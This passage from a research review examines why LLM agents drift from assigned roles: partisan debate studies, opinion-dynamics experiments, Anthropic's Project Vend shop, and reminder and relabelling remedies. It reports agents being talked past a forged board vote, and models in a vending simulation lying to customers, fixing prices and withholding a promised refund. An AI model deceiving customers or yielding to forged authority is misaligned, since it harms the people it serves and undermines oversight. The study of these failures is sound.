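The ratings are a limited measure of stance. An agent could come to see climate change as more serious and still oppose every policy to address it. Taubenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent's survey answers may not match how it argues.

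### A second test, scored by a judge

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues had a Republican agent and a Democrat agent try to win over a neutral one through opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements. They ran each debate ten times, mostly with Llama 3.2, and compared four other models. Mistral 7B, rather than the debaters themselves, read each speech and scored from 1 to 7 how strongly the speaker agreed with a specific claim, such as that the US should adopt strict gun control laws.

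Overall, the Republican agent moved towards the other two, while the Democrat and the neutral agent stayed near their starting positions. The paper describes this pattern as consistent, but it is less clear in individual topics. In the climate debate, about whether to build a polluting factory, Llama's Republican grew steadily more opposed to the factory. In the gun debate, it first became more supportive of gun control, then more opposed.

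Models may also appear stable because they repeat the same arguments round after round, as Gemma, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 often did. DeepSeek-R1 also matched its assigned politics poorly, so its scores for all three agents clustered together. This clustering reflects weak adoption of the role rather than drift.

The researchers also tested whether announcing the end of the debate changed the final speech. Their reversion ratio is

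$$R = \frac{A_{\text{mean}} - A_{\text{final}}}{A_{\text{mean}} - A_{\text{first}}}$$

where $A_{\text{first}}$ and $A_{\text{final}}$ are the scores of an agent's first and last statements and $A_{\text{mean}}$ is its average in between. An agent that opens at 6, averages 5 and closes at 3 has a ratio of −2, because it ended by moving even further from its opening position. The Republican's average ratio was −2.18 when the researchers announced the closing statement and −0.03 when they used an ordinary round instead.

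Bandaru and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's training leans Democrat. A sceptic might put little weight on it because the researchers designed the closing statement to reflect any shift in opinion, and because the ratio becomes huge whenever the average of the middle rounds is close to the opening.

### Debates among agents who agree

In the first study, the default agent took part in the debate, so the partisans might simply have been agreeing with it. Taubenfeld and colleagues removed it, and the partisans still moved in the same direction. When the researchers paired Republicans with Republicans, both agents became more moderate, with or without a default agent present, and pairs of Democrats did the same. People tend to do the opposite. In an English experiment that the paper cites, groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters grew more polarised after discussing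 government policy.

The debate format might explain this softening, since a debate seems to need someone who disagrees. An opponent's arguments cannot, because there was no opponent. Bandaru and colleagues found that when two Republican agents debated alone, one of them typically ignored its persona and took a contrary position. Taubenfeld and colleagues called the exchange a "conversation" instead and saw no significant difference, which counts against the format explanation for their own runs.

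Same-party groups did not always soften. Bandaru and colleagues found that same-party pairs did not grow more extreme on their own, but when a neutral agent joined, two Republicans grew more extreme on immigration, and two Democrats on guns and abortion. The partisans may have stayed in role because they had someone to persuade.

### Changing the model's own leaning

If the model's leaning causes the movement, changing the leaning should change where the agents end up. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B. They asked a partisan agent 100 questions about politics, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the model on these 2,000 examples. They then reran the debates with the same life stories.

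After training on Republican answers, all three agents rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on Democrat answers had the opposite effect. The shift was larger when the training could alter more of the model. In the debate on racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to 5.1 with the lightest training and to 1.9 with the heaviest. The heaviest training also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.0% to 48.6%. Adding preference training brought the rating down to 0.4.

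Because the role prompts stayed the same, this is the best causal evidence that the model's leaning matters. It is also evidence against the objection that agents were only moving towards the truth, since the retrained agents moved away from the scientific consensus on climate change.

But the experiment does not show how the model's leaning changes the agents' views, because the retrained model wrote every speech in the debate. A Democrat agent might drift towards the model's new view by itself, or Republican agents might persuade it because the model may now write better speeches for them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) makes the second explanation a serious possibility, since its main claim is that models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe. Both explanations could also account for the finding that Republicans changed their views more than Democrats.

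### Reversion or persuasion

Suppose a model favours electric-car subsidies when it has no assigned role. A researcher tells one copy to oppose them and another to support them, and after ten rounds the first copy has softened. It may have reverted to the model's default view, or the second copy may have persuaded it. Either would move it in the same direction, because the second copy is arguing for that default view.

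A no-discussion control would have each agent keep its persona and answer the same questions the same number of times, without seeing other agents' arguments. An agent that still moves towards the model's default is reverting, whereas the discussion is responsible if the agent moves only when others are arguing. A matched baseline without the role shows where the default lies, but not why an agent moved there. Neither Taubenfeld and colleagues nor Bandaru and colleagues ran the no-discussion control.

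### Ten agents, with and without a discussion

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten copies of one model discuss electric-car subsidies for 20 rounds. In each round, every copy read the statements from the previous round, wrote its own, and then rated six claims, three favouring each side. The researchers combined the ratings into a position $x$ from −1 (subsidies are wasteful) to +1 (subsidies are urgent).

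In the test closest to an assigned opponent, five agents had strongly supportive personas, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity, and five had strongly opposed ones. Two measures describe how well the $n$ agents kept their positions over $T$ rounds:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i(T) - x_i(0)|, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign} x_i(T) = \operatorname{sign} x_i(0)\big]$$

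$D$ is the average distance agents moved, and $S$ is the share of agents that finished on the side where they began. The table also gives the standard deviation of final opinions.

| Model | $D$ alone | $D$ in discussion | Spread alone | Spread in discussion | $S$ in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
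| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent in all five models stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, 60% of the Opus 5 agents stayed on their side and a fifth crossed to the other, which suggests that the remaining fifth ended exactly in the middle. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that committed personas are stable by themselves and that interaction destabilizes them.

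That is true of changes of side, but an agent can move a long way without changing sides. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol moved about half as far alone as in discussion, so roughly half of their movement did not require an opponent. The Opus 5 agents' narrow spread when alone suggests that they had drifted towards the centre without hearing any arguments.

How strongly the personas hold their views also matters. Another test used ten personas with firm but less committed views, such as a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars. The initial spread of views was 0.47. Among Opus 5 agents, it fell to 0.16 in discussion and 0.14 when they were alone, so the discussion added nothing to the convergence. Among GPT-4.1 agents, it rose to 0.60 when they were alone.

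### Models that hold or widen the division

The differences between the models do not follow their age. GPT-4.1, from 2025, and Gemini 3.7 Flash kept two separate camps, while the newer Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies grew more extreme in discussion, from an average of 0.67 to 0.91. When the researchers labelled agents by group and gave more weight to their own side's views, only GPT-4.1's less committed population spread further apart, from 0.47 to 0.58.

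Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues described the pull by fitting several standard models of opinion change to the runs with less committed personas. In one model, every agent drifts towards a single fixed point regardless of its peers, which is close to a formal statement of reversion. It fitted Gemini 3.7 Flash best in four of five runs, with the fixed point at −0.29, slightly against subsidies. A model in which agents average their peers' views while partly keeping their starting positions fitted GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 best.

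These fits describe how opinions moved better than they explain why. In the best fit for Opus 5, peer influence accounts for the convergence, yet the same population converged just as far without peers. The best fit for Gemini also changed when the topic was a four-day working week.

The study, unlike the 2024 debates, included no agent without a persona to show each model's own view. Agents in its control condition neither heard other agents nor wrote statements, so the effects of hearing and writing can't be separated. Each condition had only three to five runs.

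*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) separates the effect of hearing others from the effect of writing one's own arguments. It has three agents from each side debate for three rounds and adds two controls. In the sealed monologue, each agent speaks but sees only its own earlier turns. In the re-ask, agents answer the survey again without speaking. The difference between the two controls gives the effect of arguing one's own case, and the difference between the monologue and the full debate gives the effect of hearing the other speakers.

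Even when other speakers cause an agent to change its position, they may not have persuaded it, because the agent may simply be going along with the majority. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) addresses this for multiple-choice questions by showing agents either their peers' answers alone or the answers with the reasoning behind them. An agent that switches after seeing only the answers was not persuaded by its peers' reasoning. Nobody seems to have applied this comparison to assigned partisans.

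### Swapping the partner

Another way to tell the explanations apart is to change the partner model. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates of 20 rounds on whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. The Opponent agent had to argue for human causes, for natural causes or from a neutral position, while its partner had no assigned view. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each played both roles, against themselves and each other.

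Ratings ran from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes). With no assigned view, Luna began at 5.91 and Gemini at 4.72. Opponents told to argue for natural causes began at 2.59, so they were weak advocates from the start. They ended at 3.89, on the human-causes side of the midpoint.

| Opponent | Partner | Opponent's average shift | Partner's average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | +1.23 | −0.11 |
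| Luna | Gemini | +1.16 | −0.93 |
| Gemini | Gemini | +0.07 | −0.63 |
| Gemini | Luna | −0.79 | +0.03 |

Luna moved towards human causes by nearly the same amount whichever partner it had, even though the Gemini partner was moving the opposite way. A return to Luna's own view explains this better than persuasion does. Neither explanation fits Gemini well. As an Opponent, it moved away from a Luna partner whose view hardly changed, and Gemini partners with no assigned view also drifted towards natural causes. The study had no solo control, so Gemini's drift could come from the long exchange itself.

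The Opponents were also agreeable. On each turn they had to accept, reject or ignore the other side's argument, and they accepted 87.2% of the time, or 96.0% when Luna debated Luna. A third of the Opponents had been told to argue for human causes and so had little to dispute, but the rate is still high for an assigned opponent. Siahkamari and colleagues also told half the Opponents to manipulate and persuade their partner. This had no consistent effect, and these Opponents still accepted 86.3% of arguments. The instruction named a goal but no tactic, much like the prompt that told buyers to get a low price, after which they still opened near their budget.

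Agreeing can itself be a default. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing a peer. The weight an agent gives its peer is

$$\lambda = \frac{x_i' - x_i}{x_j - x_i}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the agent's confidence before and after, and $x_j$ is the peer's. A value of 1 means that the agent adopts the peer's view, 0 that it ignores the peer, and a negative value that it moves further away. All three happened in some form, so hearing an opponent can also harden an agent. But in simulations built from these measurements, populations of four of the eight models drifted into confident belief in false claims. Dhayalkar attributes this to a small bias towards assent in each exchange. An agent with that bias would give way even to an opponent whose view was far from the model's own.

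### Stubborn agents

If a model gives way too easily, more stubbornness should help it stay opposed. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) measured stubbornness in a game where up to 36 agents try to agree on one of two colours. Each agent earns £0.20 if the group settles on its preferred colour, £0.15 if it settles on the other, and nothing if the group never agrees. They counted a move as stubborn when an agent chose a different colour from most of its neighbours.

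GPT-5.6 Sol was the least stubborn model and reached consensus in 129 of 180 games, while six open models together reached it in 165 of 2,160. Across all the games, more stubborn moves correlated with less consensus (−0.44). Some of that correlation is built into the measure, since a group whose agents keep differing from their neighbours has by definition not reached consensus.

GPT-5.6 Sol yields readily here, as it did in the subsidy discussions, but the game rewards agents for giving way. An agent loses a quarter of the prize by accepting the other colour and can lose all of it by refusing. Switching colour is therefore a sensible way to pursue the assigned aim, and only weak evidence of reversion. The open models' results show that holding out can be just as unhelpful. In one set of 30 games, Qwen 2.5 72B never left its preferred colour, and no game ended in agreement.

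*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network in which, unlike in Jones and colleagues' study, some agents are told to be stubborn. Each agent is given one of five verbal descriptions of how strongly it resists changing its mind. Whenever an agent reads a post, the model receives that description and the agent's current opinion, and returns an updated opinion. It sees no earlier conversation, so the instruction to be stubborn never competes with a growing transcript.

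## A strict manager and a lenient shopkeeper: Anthropic's Project Vend

An agent that runs a shop has to keep to its role for months while its records pile up and its customers ask for favours. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, began Project Vend, a trial in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. When the shopkeeper gave too much away, they put a second Claude agent above it as a strict manager, whose job was to refuse the shopkeeper's requests, with real money at stake.

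### Why the first shopkeeper gave discounts

The shopkeeper, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of its system prompt, which made Claudius the owner of a vending machine, told it to generate profits, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack, a workplace chat service.

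Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, cutting prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would drop the discount codes, but according to Anthropic, it was offering them again within days.

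Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, but that can't explain all of Claudius's mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Agreeing would have pleased the customer and made a large profit. Claudius also priced metal cubes without looking up what they cost. A stricter attitude would have made it less lenient but would not have corrected this poor business judgment.

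### The manager's orders and powers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. The new manager, Seymour Cash, was the business's chief executive and ran on the same model as Claudius. A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other merchandise.

Cash could set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents. In one message, Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, required its own approval for all financial decisions, and banned prices with a margin under 50%. The message ended with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." Judging by the other figures in the message, Cash got the remaining gap to the target wrong by about $64.

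Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, explained the manager's purpose in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview. When a customer asked for something free, the helpful answer was yes, so the team wanted another agent to keep Claudius in check. They prompted the manager "super hard to be super capitalistic" and to put profit first.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

The results point in both directions.

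| Measure | After Cash became manager |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests for leniency that Cash denied | Over 100 |
| Requests for leniency that Cash approved | About eight times as many |

Cash therefore approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment. That rate could mean that Cash was lenient, or that Claudius forwarded mostly reasonable requests. Discounts fell, but not necessarily because Cash was strict. Claudius now had to ask before cutting a price, and that requirement alone may have led it to offer fewer discounts.

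The refunds and credits are more damaging to Cash's record, because Anthropic counts them as entirely lost revenue, while a discount gives up only part of the price. Anthropic does not give the amounts, but suppose a shop gave 50 discounts of $2 in a month, along with 5 refunds and 5 credits of $10 each, for a total of $200. If those numbers changed as Project Vend's did, the shop would give 10 discounts, 15 refunds and 10 credits, for a total of $270. Some refunds were presumably owed for orders that went wrong, and the number of sales may have changed too. But Project Vend's shop could have given far fewer discounts and still been no less generous overall.

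Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared during the second phase. Anthropic suspects the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

### How the two agents came to agree

In the interview, Axel Backlund, the other co-founder of Andon Labs, described how disagreements between Cash and Claudius usually went. Cash began as a tough manager who watched the margins. Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Cash would decide to make an exception. The two went back and forth until they largely agreed.

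Petersson hypothesized that however hard the prompt pushes the agents, "deep down they are still helpful assistants". In his account, after a few hours of conversation their context consists mostly of their own messages, and they converge on the behavior they were trained to have. His hypothesis combines the two main explanations for why roles weaken, the trained persona and the growing transcript.

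Backlund's description also fits a simpler explanation. Claudius passed on one hard-luck story at a time, and Cash seldom had evidence against it. A human manager who heard only the customer's case might approve most requests too. To test this, Andon Labs could have given Cash the same requests without the conversation with Claudius. If Cash still approved nearly all of them, the conversation would not be the cause.

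The convergence did not come from disobedience. A manager can keep all its authority and still use it to grant whatever its subordinate asks. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers an unnamed deployment with the same structure, in which a chief executive oversaw two operations agents. In months of operation, the company never saw an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the chief executive.

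### Overnight conversations

Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Cash and Claudius had been writing to each other all night. In the exchange that Anthropic published, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE", and Claudius called this the pinnacle of achievement. Claudius then listed the night's results: 12 hours and 47 minutes, growth from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline", four continents, and 27 notes recording the journey. Anthropic compares these conversations to the blissful state that two copies of Claude Opus 4 reached when left to talk freely.

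The published messages still mentioned revenue and a sales pipeline long after any business was being done. Anthropic eventually stopped the rambling with more forceful prompts.

Andon Labs found that models' language became more grandiose as they talked to themselves and each other, and that agents wrote less professionally to one another than to customers. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the operations agent promised more than $500 a month at "zero risk". The chief executive called this an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION" and told it to proceed. A strict manager would have questioned the promise of that income without risk.

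This can happen without a partner. When Andon Labs' staff were slow to process some refunds, the chief executive's private reasoning filled with all-caps text about a "nuclear payment apocalypse", and the agent created many useless notes and tasks.

The manager, Cash, therefore resembled a helpful assistant more in its decisions than in its tone. As its aim moved closer to the default assistant's, its tone drifted further away, into talk of empires that an assistant with no role would not normally produce. Someone judging Cash by its tone would have thought it the harshest of the agents.

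### A forged board vote

The clearest record of the manager giving in comes from outside Anthropic. In November 2025, the company lent the shop to the staff of the Wall Street Journal, who had reason to try to break it. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7 without a manager and initially refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. After nearly 70 journalists joined the chat, it bought a PlayStation, gave it away, and cut all its prices to zero.

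After a week, the newsroom moved to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Cash in charge. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Then Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, posted forged minutes of a board meeting. In them, the board suspended Cash's approval powers and halted all sales for profit.

Claudius told Cash that the notes looked like fraud. Cash replied that its authority stood until someone proved otherwise, and that Long had to get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting. After more discussion between the two agents, Cash accepted the vote and everything was free again.

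Both agents gave the right answer at first, so a lack of insight doesn't explain the failure. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context window had filled up, which would make it easier to lose track of goals and priorities. But a chief executive is supposed to obey the board, and the failure was in checking whether the vote had taken place, so this isn't simply a case of a hard bargainer turning kind. The Journal prints Cash's refusal and only summarises what followed, so it is unclear whether Claudius, the reporters or the length of the exchange changed Cash's mind.

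### Procedures and pressure from above

Anthropic judged that one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure. Before it answered a request for a new product, it had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were realistic. Pressure from the chief executive "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance".

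The procedure specified an action and when to take it, as did the instruction that kept sellers from budging in controlled bargaining. Cash, the manager, had a general aim and had to work out what it required in each case. The procedure also supplied facts. A shopkeeper that knows a cube cost $80 can see that selling it for $60 loses money, but one that has only a stern manager may not.

Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which made them decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice". It also thinks that the manager, Cash, had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper because both were the same model. When one employee asked to lock in a price for January onions, Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the midpoint of its estimated wholesale price range. The shop would pay the difference if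 the price rose and collect it if the price fell. Neither agent pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. The offer also included no fee or margin, although Cash's own rule required 50%.

Suppose Claudius and Cash each miss a bad deal with probability $q$. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability $q^2$, so with $q = 0.3$, Cash would cut the share of bad deals that get through from 30% to 9%. If they always miss the same deals, the share stays at 30%, because Cash catches none of the ones Claudius missed. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between, but nobody measured where. Overlapping mistakes would remain a problem even if Cash never softened.

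Reminders from people worked better. Andon Labs reports that an agent's priorities recovered when the company's staff or well-meaning customers reminded it of its profit goal and asked whether its plans were feasible. Cash's messages were supposed to do roughly the same thing, so the difference may lie in the senders and how much they knew.

### Many changes and no control group

Anthropic did not design Project Vend to isolate the effect of a manager. During the second phase, it also changed these things:

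- The underlying model, twice.
- The tools. Claudius could now always see what its stock had cost, search the web with a browser, keep records of customers, and collect payment before it ordered.
- The prompts, including instructions against unwise discounts.
- The business, which gained a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London.

Anthropic says there was no clear boundary between the phases. Any of the first three changes could have reduced discounts even without a manager, and a shopkeeper that sees its costs has an obvious reason to stop selling below them.

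The customers' behavior also changed. By the second phase, Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pushing for deals and had moved on to other tricks, and fewer requests would mean fewer discounts even if neither agent had become firmer. The customers also enjoyed fooling the shop, and Andon Labs counted several attempts on most days at every one of its sites. Such customers choose the weakest point and keep pressing, so the shop's leniency toward them is little evidence of how it would treat ordinary buyers.

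A better test would run the same shop on the same model with Cash as manager, without Cash, with a manager built on a different model, and with ordinary software enforcing the 50% margin. Without these comparisons, we cannot attribute the 80% fall in discounts to Cash or treat the 89% approval rate as a measure of Cash's drift.

This one deployment still shows that a manager can fail to stay strict despite a forceful instruction to put profit first and formal power over the agent it was meant to restrain. It also shows failures that a ten-round negotiation is too short to produce, such as the two agents spending a night congratulating each other. It would take experiments with many runs to learn how often managers of this kind give way and which of the causes matters most.

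### Later versions of the agents

The pairing worked better with newer models. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund said that Cash now handled new projects while Claudius dealt with daily requests, and that Claudius quoted sensible prices without much supervision. Cash had also become sterner. When Claudius bought an item that Cash had reserved for itself, Cash said this was the third time Claudius had not followed orders and that they would have to discuss its job. Claudius had started the purchase before it received the order.

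By June 2026, Petersson doubted that humans could run the Anthropic machine much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His company builds these agents, so his assessment is not independent. A newer agent, Vendo, also rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead when Fortune's journalists tested it. However, the letter was meant to authorise goods Vendo had refused, not to get it to lower its prices.

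Simulated shops give the strongest reason to doubt that these models are always helpful assistants underneath. Petersson said that in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards had lied to customers and fixed prices with rival agents. Opus 4.6 promised one customer a refund and never paid it, after reasoning that every dollar mattered. OpenAI's and Google's recent models almost never did such things. Telling the models to pursue only profit made them more aggressive, and telling them they were scored only on ethics stopped the behaviour. But the customers were simulated, and the models behaved worse when told this. A model that cheats in the simulation might therefore still give free goods to a real colleague.

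## Reminders, rewritten context and training that keep a role in place

Attempts to keep a role in place also help show why models drift from it. If fading attention is the cause, repeating the prompt should restore the role, whereas a trained pull towards the assistant should be corrected mainly by retraining. As with split-softmax, a remedy's failure is stronger evidence about the cause than its success.

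### Reminders for a simulated student

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of reminder. They told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B to play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who is telling a friend about the school day. The prompt described symptoms such as losing focus, interrupting and missing deadlines, which were frequent in one version and occasional in the other. DeepSeek played the friend, a sympathetic listener. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them by the student.

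After every four turns, the same four models rated those turns on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire, without seeing the student's prompt. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 54. With no reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first check to 7.6 at the last.

The researchers tried three kinds of message to the student:

- The full prompt, word for word.
- A short reminder, two sentences long, to remember the persona in the system prompt and continue in a way that reflects it.
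- A specific correction. Another model compared the student's latest score on each questionnaire item with its score in the first four turns, then wrote two to four sentences on which behaviours to show more or less of in the current situation.

The software sent the messages either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the total score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. It sent the specific correction only when a score change triggered the message. The software removed each message after the student's next reply, and the friend never saw it.

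| Message | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full prompt | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full prompt | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the part of the conversation after turn 8, when the messages could first have an effect. Without reminders, the score fell by 19.9 points in total, with about 8 points lost between turns 4 and 8 and about 12 over the next five checks, or 2.4 per check. Over the whole conversation, the specific corrections reduced the loss by about 61%, the full prompt by about a third, and the short reminder by a fifth.

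Intervening only after drift was no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule, and it used more messages, because the role has already slipped by the time the trigger acts. The full prompt did better than the short reminder when the researchers pooled all the conversations, but the difference was not significant for either version of the student alone. For the student with occasional symptoms, the short reminder was not reliably better than no intervention.

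### What the reminders show about fading

The reminders helped only briefly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points on average when a full-prompt reminder came between two checks, and fell by 5.2 points when none did. The 5.2-point fall includes the steep early drop, so it exaggerates the contrast.

If the role had weakened only because the prompt's influence faded, repeating the prompt in full just before a reply should have restored most of it. But the last score, 13.2, comes from the turns right after a reminder and is half the first score. Each check covers two of the student's replies, only one of which directly followed the reminder, so the score probably understates the reminder's immediate effect. Even so, fading is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

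Some of the decline may not be drift. A student who has described the forgotten homework by turn 4 has less reason to bring it up at turn 24, and the judges saw only the latest turns. The study had no human students for comparison, and no student without ADHD. Running out of new things to say could also help explain why the specific corrections worked so well, since they gave the student something new to do.

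The specific corrections also had a scoring advantage, because the list of behaviours to correct came from the same questionnaire that measured the student's behaviour. Leins and colleagues acknowledge that the student may have learned to fit the questionnaire without becoming a better portrayal. They also can't tell how much of the gain came from the wording, the extra model or the information about recent scores.

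The target was the behaviour the student had shown in its first four turns, so a seller that opened too softly would get help staying just as soft. Even so, the result fits the cases of Anthropic's shopkeeper and the unyielding sellers, where naming a behaviour worked better than naming a character or a goal.

### Labelling the transcript from each speaker's side

Repeating the prompt does not help an agent that has lost track of which lines in the transcript are its own. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) addresses this confusion in a system that generates conversations between a responder and a client who has an invented persona and a problem to discuss.

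If two agents share one transcript that labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, the labels can be right for one agent and wrong for the other. The model playing the client may then read its partner's lines as its own.

Luo and Laban's software keeps a neutral record of who spoke and what they said:

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \big((s_1, c_1), \ldots, (s_t, c_t)\big)$$

where $s_k$ is the speaker of message $k$ and $c_k$ is its text. Before agent $i$ writes, the software relabels every message from that agent's side:

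$$\phi_i(s_k) = \begin{cases} \text{SELF} & \text{if } s_k = i \\ \text{PARTNER} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The words and their order stay the same. Luo and Laban call this egocentric context projection, and they compared it with an ordinary labelled transcript, holding everything else constant.

To measure drift, they asked the client three questions before the conversation and again during it: what principles guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored drift as

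$$\text{Drift}_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0), E(A_t)\big)$$

where $E(A_0)$ and $E(A_t)$ represent the first answer and the later one. The score is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction.

Relabelling reduced drift in most cases, but not by much. Drift fell most in GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress, by 0.042, or three quarters of a standard deviation. It hardly changed in Qwen-Plus's answers about motivation, and the change in DeepSeek-V3.2 was not significant. The measure doesn't show which way a client moved, so less drift does not necessarily mean less reversion.

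The effect on echoing was much larger. The table gives the share of conversations with the ordinary transcript in which human annotators found echoing.

| Client's model | GPT-4o-mini responder | DeepSeek responder | Qwen responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With relabelling, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. In one conversation with the ordinary transcript, a client who felt overwhelmed by financial planning asked for help. In its next message, the client asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later it told the responder it was there if the responder needed to talk.

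According to the paper's main text, human annotators read every relabelled conversation, but according to a table caption, they read only those that an LLM judge had flagged. If the caption is right, they could have missed some echoing, because the judge failed to flag about 14% of the cases that humans found in the ordinary transcripts.

The judge also flagged between 3% and 24% of the relabelled conversations, and the annotators rejected all of them. Some false flags were to be expected, because the judge's published accuracy implies that it wrongly flags about one in seven conversations that contain no echoing.

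A more serious limit is that careful experiments may already label messages correctly. In self-play, each agent usually sees its own messages as its own. The traders in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study apparently did too, yet customers played by Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in about two thirds of sales. Relabelling seems necessary, but it does not prevent every kind of echoing.

### Three hypotheses about drift and echoing

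Luo and Laban offer three explanations for drift and echoing:

- Ambiguous labels. The transcript's labels do not match the agent's own point of view, so it continues the conversation in the wrong role.
- Post-training. A model playing a client returns to the advising it was trained for, as Shekkizhar and colleagues also suggested.
- Feedback. The agents copy each other's slips, so a small one grows.

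Their experiment changed only the labels, so it directly tests only the first explanation, which it strongly supports. They argue that relabelling also weakens the feedback and hides some of the effect of post-training. If so, the success of relabelling fits all three explanations and can't distinguish between them.

Their results do hint that training matters. With the same ordinary transcript, GPT-4o-mini clients echoed in 67% of conversations on average, DeepSeek clients in 26% and Qwen clients in 20%. Ambiguous labels could explain that difference only if they confuse some models more than others, and how a model handles labels depends largely on its training.

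A fixed partner would help test the feedback explanation, because it cannot copy the other agent's slips. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and subtracted the average assistant activations from the average user activations. This gave them a direction in the network that represents the user's role, much as the Assistant Axis represents the assistant's.

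The model then played the user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, while the assistant's messages came from the original transcript. The model's activation along the user direction fell as the conversations went on, whether its prompt gave only a goal or a full personal profile. Because the assistant's messages were fixed, two agents copying each other's slips could not have caused the drop, although the model's own earlier messages might have.

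Jeong and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by pushing the model's activations towards the user's role. In simulated mathematics tutoring, the messages then looked more like those of real students, and the score for writing style rose from 2.10 to 2.33 out of 5. The score for the simulated student's behaviour, such as how it approached problems, stayed at 3.13.

Strong steering also made the student a caricature. The student expressed doubt in 57% of its messages, compared with 34% for real students, and the details of individual profiles became harder to see. Steering improved the student's tone but did not make its behaviour more realistic.

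### Training a model to stay in its role

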